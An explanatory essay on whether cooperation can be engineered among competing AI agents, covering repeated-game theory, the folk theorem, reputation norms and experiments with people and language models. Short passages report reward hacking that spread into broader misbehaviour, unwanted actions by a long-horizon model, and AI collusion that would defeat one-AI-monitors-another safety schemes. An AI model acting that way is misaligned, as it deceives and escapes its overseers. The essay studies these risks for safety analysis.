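# Can Durable Cooperation Be Engineered Among Competing AI Agents With Non-Human Goals?

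## The problem: agents with different goals in competition

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, applies the term to systems that use a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) to interpret a task, operate tools and revise the plan when something fails. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's definition, which adds that agents work across several domains with limited outside control. Much of what agents do is mundane, such as booking appointments, checking stock and drafting emails (Solomon, *When AI agents interact*, 2026). But groups of agents also trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions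 to military commanders, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A company that runs every agent in a system can inspect and change any of them, but no single company can do this when the agents have different principals. When a procurement agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, for example, neither owner can look inside the other's software. Gradient Institute distinguishes settings where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules from open environments, where there is no central authority and an agent may know almost nothing about its counterpart. In both, a system of individually safe agents can still be unsafe, because some failures arise only from how the agents interact.

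### Where non-human goals come from

Non-human goals are aims that an AI agent pursues but that people do not hold in common. The term covers three different situations.

An agent's goal is most often a task from one user or firm, and these tasks can conflict even when every agent works as intended. A buyer's agent seeks a low price while a seller's agent seeks a high one, and two coding agents may have incompatible instructions for the same codebase. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table. Aligning each agent with its own principal (making it do what that principal intends) therefore cannot prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

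An agent can also acquire an aim by accident in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place, which nobody could have distinguished from learning to collect the coin during training. The evidence from language models is less clear. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learned to score well on coding tasks without doing the work went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, as Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) recount in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions by a model trained for long-running tasks, which the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused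 access and restored it in limited form after adding safeguards. Unwanted actions are weaker evidence than the coin experiment, since they need not come from any stable aim.

The remaining situation is hypothetical. Philosophers and AI researchers imagine several highly capable AIs, each with an arbitrary final goal, such as making as many copies of some object as possible, and ask how the AIs would treat one another.

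These situations differ in what people can do about them. A firm can rewrite its agent's instructions, and a court can hold the firm to a contract. If an agent has picked up an aim by accident, its principal may not know there is anything to rewrite. The imagined AI may have no principal, so any cooperation would have to depend on what the AIs stand to gain.

### What game theory needs to know about a goal

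Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists take each agent's goal as given and assign every outcome a number, called a payoff, that is higher the better the outcome serves that goal. They then ask which action gives the agent the highest payoff. One agent's payoff of 2 might represent money saved, and another's might represent faults repaired. A theorem about a pattern of payoffs therefore holds for any goals that produce that pattern, whether the agents are people, firms or machines that collect coins.

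That generality has limits, because the agents' goals still determine which game they are in. If two agents need nothing from each other and compete for nothing, they have no dilemma to solve. If every gain to one is an equal loss to the other, cooperation is impossible by definition. Researchers call the cases between these extremes mixed-motive settings, where agents can gain together but also at each other's expense. The theory also assumes that agents choose what best serves their goals, which a language model may not do.

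Human cooperation rests on more than calculation. People favour their kin, feel guilt, and follow inherited norms that they seldom examine. They also die, which limits how long anyone can hold an advantage and gives rivals a reason to wait instead of fight. An AI agent may lack all of this, although Hammond and colleagues note that models trained on human text pick up human biases. Some of those biases could reduce conflict, but others, like vengefulness or the habit of assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss, could make it worse.

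### Two games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950, is the version for two agents. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, use these payoffs:

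| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 each | agent 0, partner 3 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 3, partner 0 | 1 each |

An agent defects when it takes the action that benefits itself at the others' expense. Game theorists label the four payoffs T = 3 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 2 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone).

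The numbers come from a simple example in which two firms' agents each hold a dataset the other could use. Each agent starts with 1. An agent that prepares its data and shares it loses 1, and the other agent gains 2. If both share, each ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. If only one shares, it ends with 0 and the other with 3.

If its partner shares, an agent gets 3 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If its partner withholds, it gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. Withholding is better by 1 in both cases, so the agent does not need to predict its partner's choice or know its partner's goal. Withholding strictly dominates sharing, which means that it does better whatever the other agent chooses. Both agents can reason correctly and still end up with 1 each, when they would have had 2 each if both had shared.

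In a single round, only the order T > R > P > S matters, so raising T to 30 would not change the argument. The sizes of the payoffs also matter when agents meet again. With these payoffs, two agents that took turns exploiting each other would average 1.5 per round, less than the 2 they would get from steady cooperation.

The same trap exists in larger groups. In the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use, each of three agents can keep its contribution or put it into a common pool. For example, if each agent holds 1 unit, and the pool grows by half before the agents split it equally, each contributed unit returns 0.5 to every agent, including the contributor.

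| What the other two do | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1.5 | 2 |
| One contributes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither contributes | 0.5 | 1 |

If all three agents contribute their units, each gets 1.5, and if none does, each gets 1. A lone free-rider, which keeps its unit while the other two contribute, gets 2. A lone contributor gets 0.5. Whatever the others do, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other two agents' combined payoff by 1.

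### Equilibrium, and what there is to engineer

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma. If both agents cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, an agent that switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the agents in it. Here, each agent gets 1 at equilibrium but would get 2 if both cooperated.

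There are broadly two ways to get a better result. A developer can train or instruct the agents to put weight on others' payoffs, which in effect gives them a different game. Or a designer can change the interaction so that cooperating becomes each agent's best choice. A rule or service that does this is called a cooperation mechanism; enforceable agreements on payments are one example. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, argues for changing the interaction, because nobody can ensure that every participant in an open system receives the same moral instruction, or that agents told to give up payoff will still do so under strong pressure to earn more. Recent language models consistently defect in one-round dilemmas, which gives this argument some support. But Tewolde acknowledges that proving a cooperative equilibrium exists does not show that a language model will recognise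 it, choose it or carry it out correctly. Someone also has to build the mechanism and persuade the agents' owners to use it.

### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by what the agents' goals are and by whether people want them to cooperate at all.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, but they need to follow the same rule. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on a leftward rule based on Indian practice. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is old, but intelligence alone would not let a driver work out which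 convention a stranger follows. Communication would solve the problem because no agent in such a case gains by misleading the others, so one can announce its plan and the rest can follow.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Talk alone does not resolve it, because an agent may gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be improved for at least one agent without harming another. This includes war and mutual defection over a pair of datasets. Oddly, the definition can exclude cases where one agent exploits another. If an agent defects on a cooperator and the payoffs are 3 and 0, no change can help the loser without harming the winner, so the outcome does not count as conflict.

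Collusion is cooperation that harms people or agents outside the group. The standard example is a group of sellers that keeps prices above the competitive level. For the sellers, this is an ordinary social dilemma in which keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection, but their cooperation harms customers. A method that makes cooperation last can therefore make a cartel last too. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language models in simulated markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation among the open challenges for anti-collusion measures. Collusion is also a problem outside markets. Several proposals for keeping AI safe have one AI check another's work, and these proposals fail if the two cooperate.

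Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They see no similar reason to expect conflict and collusion to decline. Greater ability may make both worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents are better at achieving their goals.

### What would make cooperation durable

Agents may be cooperating today only because nothing has yet strained their cooperation. Cooperation is durable if it survives four kinds of strain.

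An agent's honesty in a hundred small deals is weak evidence of how it will act when it has a tempting chance to defect, such as a deal in which cheating would gain it thirty times as much or one that nobody is watching.

Cooperation must also survive selection and further training. Users abandon agents that bring poor results, and developers retrain or replace them. Hammond and colleagues point out that such changes can happen much faster in software than in biological evolution. Even if an agent cooperates in every test where defecting would benefit it, its owner may still switch to one that earns more.

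New and copied partners are another problem. Two agents with a long shared history can each punish the other for defecting, but a stranger has no such history, and software is easy to copy. Gradient Institute describes a Sybil attack, in which one agent registers several identities that vouch for each other to build a false reputation. A bad record also does little to deter an agent that can drop its name after defecting and return under a new one.

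The last threat to cooperation is a shift in power. Suppose one agent will soon become much stronger, through an upgrade or more computing power. It can promise restraint, but once it is strong it may gain nothing by keeping the promise. The other agent can foresee this and may do better to attack while it still has a chance, even though both would prefer a lasting settlement. Scholars of war call this a commitment problem, and Hammond and colleagues list the inability to make credible commitments as a major cause of costly conflict.

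### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can prove what is possible under stated assumptions, but not that real agents satisfy them. Arguments about AIs that do not yet exist can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but not how likely those assumptions are. Training experiments show what a learning process produces in a small world where the experimenter controls the payoffs. Experiments with language models test systems that people use, mostly in games that researchers designed. Data from markets and deployed agents come from settings with real stakes, where it is much harder to tell why the agents behaved as they did.

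## Repeated games: when two agents can keep cooperating

Two agents that meet only once have no reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated game, where they may meet again, each can make its later moves depend on what the other does now, so an agent that defects for a payoff of 3 today may lose more in later rounds than it gained. Whether they can keep cooperating depends largely on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten rounds when δ = 0.9 and two when δ = 0.5.

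An agent may also value later payoffs less than present ones, which has the same effect. If the chance of another round is 0.9 and the agent values a payoff in the next round at 95% of the same payoff now, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

### How a threat can sustain cooperation

Suppose that both agents play grim trigger: each cooperates until anyone defects, and then defects forever. While both cooperate, an agent gets R in every round. A payoff that is k rounds away counts for δᵏ times its size, so the whole stream is worth

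R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets T once. Its partner then defects in every later round, and the best reply is to defect as well, which pays P each time. This stream is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

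With T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, the threshold is 1/2. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 20 and defecting is worth 3 + 9 = 12. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4. An agent cannot gain by waiting to defect later, because the future looks the same from every round. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, since an agent whose partner will defect forever does best to defect too.

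A large enough temptation can end cooperation that is stable in ordinary rounds. An agent that defects in an ordinary round gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every later round, a loss worth δ/(1 − δ) in total. If one deal offers a gain of 30, the threat of that loss deters defection only if δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 30, which requires a δ of at least about 0.97. Two agents with δ = 0.9 could trade honestly for years and still defect when such a deal unexpectedly came up.

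Punishment can also be temporary. Suppose that after a defection both agents defect for two rounds and then cooperate again. The defector loses δ + δ² from the punishment, which outweighs its gain of 1 if δ is above about 0.62. Brief punishments therefore require more patience than grim trigger, but they do less damage if the defection was a mistake.

### The folk theorem

Many other arrangements can be equilibria. James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more, on average, than an equilibrium of the single round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended this to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. The result holds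 for every two-player game, and for larger games under a condition that lets players reward those who carry out punishments.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can guarantee itself at least 1 per round, because the worst its partner can do is defect. Sufficiently patient agents can therefore sustain any feasible split that gives each of them more than 1 per round, whatever their goals are.

This includes unequal splits. For example, two agents might both cooperate in two rounds out of every three, and in the third the first might defect while the second cooperates. The first agent then averages about 2.33 per round and the second about 1.33, which is still more than the 1 it would get from permanent defection. Grim trigger can keep the second agent cooperating if δ is at least about 0.83.

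Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, for the same reason as in a single round. The theorem does not select one of these equilibria, which is a serious gap when different companies build the agents. One agent might expect equal cooperation while the other expects to defect every third round. Each strategy would work against a partner that expected the same arrangement, but together they would lead to punishment.

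### Trusting a partner enough to start

Grim trigger's threshold of 1/2 assumes that an agent knows its partner will play grim trigger too. Suppose instead that it thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round. It compares these totals:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
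| **Agent always defects** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Grim trigger is at least as good if the sum of its row is at least the sum of the other row. The δP/(1 − δ) terms cancel, and multiplying the rest by 1 − δ leaves R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), so

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

With the running payoffs, this threshold is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Above it, cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to play either strategy. More generally, with these payoffs, an agent should start by cooperating if it believes its partner will play grim trigger with probability at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1/3 at δ = 0.75 and 1/9 at δ = 0.9.

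People's behaviour in the laboratory fits the second threshold better than the first, though neither fits closely. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; journal version 2018) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. The participants played several matches, each a complete repeated game with a fixed partner and a random end. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round of a match.

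| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

With experience, people largely stopped cooperating in games where no equilibrium supported it. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, they cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. Risk dominance did not guarantee that most people would cooperate, and cooperation rates were high only where δ was well above the threshold.

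The sucker's payoff S explains part of the gap. It does not appear in the formula for the first threshold, but it matters to anyone unsure whether their partner will cooperate. In one experiment with δ = 0.75, a lone cooperator lost eight times what each player would have gained from mutual cooperation. Cooperation was an equilibrium because δ was above the first threshold of 1/2, but it was below the second threshold of 9/10, and hardly anyone cooperated.

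People's motives in these games matter as much as their success when applying the results to agents with non-human goals. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between altruism and cooperation in games where cooperation was an equilibrium. In one of the studies they review, most participants said they mainly wanted to earn the most points in the long run. This suggests that this kind of cooperation doesn't require kindness, although the participants were still people with human habits and norms.

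Simple learning programs have no such habits, so they give a cleaner test. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) studied programs that estimate from experience how much each action will eventually earn. The programs learned to cooperate only where a cooperative equilibrium existed, and did so more often as cooperation became risk-dominant. People cooperated a little even where cooperation was not an equilibrium. These thresholds had little bearing on how often ChatGPT cooperated, and Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that language models' cooperation in repeated games did not depend on δ.

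### Axelrod's tournaments

The theory shows which strategies can sustain cooperation with a matching partner, but an agent in an open system may meet almost any strategy. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod explored how strategies fare against varied opponents by inviting people to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every program played every other, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. It also won the second, which had 63 entries and matches of undisclosed length.

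Tit-for-tat can only tie its partner in a match or fall behind, by at most the payoff gap from one unanswered defection. It won Axelrod's tournaments because it scored well with many different partners. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it was never first to defect, it retaliated, it forgave, it was not designed to outscore its partner, and it was simple enough for others to understand.

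In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving 1980s code. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. But the field suited it, since many entrants had seen the results of the first tournament and designed programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, most of the top places went to programs that computers had trained for the game, and these exploited weaker opponents. The best original entry, which was not tit-for-tat, came 16th. A designer therefore cannot pick the best strategy without some idea of which other strategies it will meet.

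### Mistaken moves

Axelrod's programs always played the move they selected. A deployed agent might miss a deadline or send a file that arrives damaged, and its partner may be unable to tell such a failure from defection.

Two tit-for-tat agents respond badly to such a slip. If one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, while the first returns to cooperating because it copies the other's previous move. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 1.5 per round instead of 2. A further slip can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Nothing in the strategy favours cooperation over defection, so over a long enough match each agent becomes as likely to defect as to cooperate, and the average falls to 1.5 however rare the slips are. Grim trigger is even less forgiving, because a single slip ends cooperation for good. If each agent slips in 1% of its moves, the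 first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average.

One fix is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. An agent that forgives too often would be exploited. With the running payoffs, an agent gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 in the next round if its partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability q, the agent does not benefit from defecting as long as 2δ(1 − q) ≥ 1, or q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ). The partner can therefore forgive up to 44% of defections at δ = 0.9, but none at δ = 0.5.

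Another repair is win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After one agent defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues note that tit-for-tat and grim trigger cannot correct mistaken defections in this way. Their learning programs often adopted win-stay lose-shift, though people rarely do. With the running payoffs, however, a deliberate defector gains 1 immediately and loses only 1 in the next round, so defecting pays at any δ below 1. A version that punishes for two rounds removes this problem if δ is above about 0.62.

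Tournament results also favour forgiveness when moves can go wrong. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. One of the entries that overtook it plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation. People also tend to be more forgiving when moves can go wrong. In an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, a computer reversed some of the participants' choices, usually one in eight. An estimated 74% of players used cooperative strategies that tolerated or forgave defections, compared with 47% when no choices were reversed.

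### When each agent sees something different

Mistakes are easier to handle if both agents see the same record. In what game theorists call private monitoring, each agent instead gets its own unreliable report of what the other did and cannot see the other's report. For example, a buyer's agent might record a late delivery when the seller's agent has a record of sending the goods on time.

If an agent is certain that its partner is cooperating, it should treat any report of defection as an error and ignore it. But if it ignores such reports, its partner can defect without being punished. Under common assumptions about the errors, this rules out any cooperative equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. Theorists have found cooperative equilibria in which agents randomise, but these take careful construction.

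People can cooperate even when some reports of each other's moves are wrong. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment with δ = 0.9 in which 10% of reports were wrong. In later matches, 61% of participants cooperated in the first round when reports were private, compared with 73% when both players could see them and 65% when there were no errors. Accuracy made a bigger difference in another study, where first-round cooperation was 78% when reports were right 90% of the time and 44% when they were right 60% of the time. In a third, much smaller experiment of 16 people, cooperation was 68% when the experimenters revealed afterwards which payoffs they had altered and 21% when they did not. For software agents, a shared log of what each side sent and received would let both sides see the same reports.

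### Agents that forget

To reward or punish a partner, an agent needs some record of earlier rounds. If neither agent has one, each round is in effect a separate game and both should defect. But the record can be very short. Tit-for-tat uses only the partner's last move, and Kasberger and colleagues describe a version of grim trigger that uses only the previous round. Operators can therefore clear most of an agent's memory and still leave reciprocity possible, as long as the agent keeps a record of its most recent interactions with each partner.

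Showing language models more of a game's history can make them cooperate less. In theory a longer record cannot hurt, because an agent can ignore the older part, but language models do not always do so. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of seven openly available models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with δ = 0.99. Agents mostly defected when they had no memory, and many cooperated most when they could see only a few past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds of history and 21% with 80.

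Cooperation fell mainly because of what the history contained. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered. An old defection that remains in an agent's memory can keep prompting retaliation, much as an accidental defection does between two tit-for-tat players. Clearing an agent's memory could therefore end the retaliation as well as erase the basis for trust.

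### A known last round

An agent with a fixed deployment period poses a different problem. Suppose two agents both know they will meet exactly 100 times. In round 100, cooperating cannot earn either agent any later cooperation, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, rules out cooperation however long the game is.

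People do not defect from the start of a finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma, and Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that rational players need not either. In their model, one player, Col, sees a small chance that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat. If Row is actually free to choose, it has a reason to hide this, because once it defects without provocation, Col knows that Row is free to choose, and backward induction leads both to defect from then on. Row therefore imitates tit-for-tat until near the end, and Col benefits from cooperating with it.

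The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of Col's doubt but not on the game's length. With the running payoffs, if Col thinks there is a 10% chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 82 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, so cooperation could last much longer. Still, the result guarantees much cooperation only in long games, such as one of 5,000 rounds, and little in a game of 50.

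Cooperation also requires the right kind of doubt about the other player. If Col suspects that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, but both know that Col does not, both defect in every round. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation becomes possible but not certain. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well.

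Uncertainty about when the game ends can also help sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium even if both players always know the number of rounds to within one, and nearly always know it exactly. The result depends on the number not being common knowledge, which would require that both players know it, that each knows the other knows it, and so on without limit. An operator might therefore avoid announcing exactly when it will retire an agent.

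Laboratory evidence mostly supports the idea that an uncertain end helps sustain cooperation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared matches of fixed length with matches that ended at random, and people cooperated more when the end was random. In fixed-length games, cooperation typically collapses towards the end. A later study found no difference in overall group contributions, but they dropped more sharply in games with a fixed end.

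Whether retirement is an agent's last round depends on whose payoff it pursues. If the agent serves a firm that will replace it with another agent, and partners hold the firm responsible for both agents, the game continues after the replacement, so the agent has a reason to protect its successor's reputation. An agent with an unintended goal that it can pursue only while running does not have that reason.

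Designers can also make each exchange smaller. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a survey of how strategies evolve, recommends dividing a single prisoner's dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain end. For example, two firms' agents could exchange their datasets in a hundred parts, so that neither could gain much by withholding the next part.

### Unequal patience

The threshold for grim trigger applies to each agent separately. If one agent has δ = 0.9 and the other has δ = 0.4, the second gains 1 by defecting and loses only 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, in later rounds. It will defect no matter how patient its partner is. This could easily happen when one agent is on a long contract and the other is about to be shut down by its owner.

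The patient agent may be able to secure cooperation by giving its partner part of its payoff. Suppose it transfers 0.2 after each round in which both cooperate. The impatient agent then gets 2.2 per round, which makes cooperating just as good as defecting at δ = 0.4. The patient agent keeps 1.8 and does at least as well as it would by defecting if its own δ is at least 0.6. An unequal split can therefore make up for a difference in patience, provided the agents can transfer payoffs and work out how much is needed.

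Agents may not know how patient their partners are. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) models agents that each have a private discount factor, the weight they give to future payoffs, and learn about their partners from past moves. Kang proves that their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, under assumptions that include each agent giving its partner's true strategy some probability at the start. The proof does not show that this equilibrium will be cooperative. Agents that predict only their partner's next move and respond to it settle into an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Kang's simulations with a small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, matched these predictions, and cooperation that depended on future rounds required the model to compare whole courses of play.

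## Many agents: strangers, reputations and disposable identities

An agent in an open system may deal with thousands of others, many of them only once. Group size alone is not a problem if everyone can see what everyone does. Suppose n agents play the public goods game repeatedly. Each has 1 unit per round, and the pool multiplies contributions by m, where 1 < m < n, and divides the total equally among all n agents. If everyone contributes, each gets m. An agent that withholds while the rest contribute gets 1 + m(n − 1)/n. If the others play grim trigger, nobody contributes after that and each agent gets 1 per round.

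The two-agent threshold was (T − R)/(T − P). Here T − R is 1 − m/n and T − P is m(n − 1)/n, so cooperation is an equilibrium if

δ ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

With m = 1.5, the threshold is 0.5 for three agents and about 0.63 for ten, and it rises toward a limit of 2/3 as the group grows. *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky's (2022) survey of the theory, makes the more general point that if everyone sees every action, there is no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder in large groups.

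### One error among a hundred agents

Errors damage cooperation far more than group size alone does. If each of 100 agents fails to contribute 1% of the time, everyone contributes in only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of rounds. Under grim trigger, cooperation then has about a 5% chance of surviving three rounds. Going from ten agents to 100 raises the patience threshold only from 0.63 to 0.66, but the first error comes in about the first or second round instead of the tenth.

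If the group tolerates a few missing contributions, it also tolerates some deliberate defection. Suppose the 100 agents stop cooperating for good only when at least four contributions are missing in the same round. Accidents alone cause this about once in 54 rounds. An agent that withholds on purpose raises the chance of collapse in that round from 1.8% to 7.8%, which is enough to deter it only if its δ is at least about 0.99. Wolitzky reports a general result of this kind. If a group can only reward or punish all its members together, and each member sometimes errs, the expected length of the game must grow almost exponentially with the size of the group for cooperation to last.

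Punishing only the defector avoids this, but the group has to know who defected. It can learn that from a log of each agent's contributions, but not from a market price or the level of pollution in a shared river.

### Punishment that spreads among strangers

In many settings, agents meet in pairs with changing partners rather than sharing a common pool. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that such a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only what has happened to itself. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects on it, and then defects against everyone. Defection therefore spreads from partner to partner until the agent that started it meets defectors wherever it goes.

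The number of defecting agents can at most double each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to reach 1,000 agents and twenty to reach a million. The delay therefore grows slowly with the size of the population, and so does the patience agents need to sustain cooperation.

However, a victim may not want to pass the punishment on. If nearly everyone else is still cooperating, a patient victim may do better to keep cooperating and slow the spread of defection. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder, for example by letting the whole population restart cooperation at random moments. The punishment is then just severe enough to deter an agent from defecting first, and the agent prefers to join in once defection has begun to spread. Ellison also proved that this version survives small amounts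 of error.

Cooperation among strangers does not survive a few agents that always defect. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky studied a population in which each agent has a small, independent chance of being such an agent. In a large enough population, average payoffs fall close to those of mutual defection, no matter how patient the other agents are. Nobody knows exactly how many permanent defectors there are, so one more is hard to tell from chance variation and changes the others' behaviour very little. An ordinary agent can therefore defect in every round and lose almost none of the others' cooperation. This matters for open systems of AI agents, because nobody can guarantee that a population of thousands contains no malicious or badly configured ones.

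Recognising partners helps if the same pairs meet often, because each pair can then play its own two-agent game. If an agent has many partners and meets each one rarely, it learns about them too slowly for recognition alone to work. In theory, gossip restores cooperation because when two agents meet, each can pass on what it knows about everyone else. Information about a defector then spreads much faster than it would through the defector's own meetings.

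### What a reputation has to record

Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when an agent that helps one partner earns help from others. The simplest reputation record would count how often an agent has cooperated and defected. But suppose agent A defects on B because B has cheated many others, and A's next partner, C, sees only that A defected. If C punishes A, agents have a reason not to punish cheats, but if C ignores the defection, agents can also defect on honest partners without being punished.

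C needs to know whom the defection was aimed at. *A tale of two defectors* (2003) compares a rule that scores agents only on their acts with a rule based on standing, under which an agent may defect on a partner in bad standing without losing its own good standing. It shows that when agents sometimes make mistakes, scoring only acts cannot support cooperation, while the standing rule can resist invasion by other strategies.

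Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched more widely in 2004 for norms that keep cooperation stable and found eight, now known as the leading eight. These norms agree on five of the eight possible cases:

| Agent's standing | Partner's standing | After cooperating, the agent is | After defecting, the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | (norms differ) | good |
| Bad | Good | good | bad |
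| Bad | Bad | (norms differ) | (norms differ) |

Each of the three open cases can be settled in two ways, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. All eight let an agent punish a bad partner without losing its good reputation, and let a bad agent recover its reputation by cooperating with a good one. Wolitzky reaches a similar conclusion from repeated games. If agents see only a partner's past actions, cooperation may depend on the exact payoffs, but if they also see the context of those actions, cooperation is possible quite generally.

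The leading eight norms depend on everyone agreeing about who is good. If C never heard that B was a cheat, C marks A as bad when A defects on B. Anyone who then cooperates with A or punishes A may look bad to somebody else, and small disagreements can multiply until cooperation breaks down. Scoring agents on a scale, instead of labelling them good or bad, is a partial remedy because one disputed act does not reverse a reputation. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* reports a proof by Laura Schmid and colleagues that populations using four such norms recover from disagreement more often and faster. Too fine a scale does worse, however. A public register would remove more of the disagreement if its entries were true.

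### Who bears the cost of punishing

*The Evolution of Norms* asks why A should punish B for what B did to C, an old puzzle for all such schemes. In the prisoner's dilemma, A has an easy reason once the record includes standing, because defecting against a partner in bad standing earns A more than cooperating and doesn't harm A's reputation. Other punishments may require an agent to turn down a profitable deal or spend time documenting what went wrong, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. Punishing is then a public good, and agents are tempted to leave it to others.

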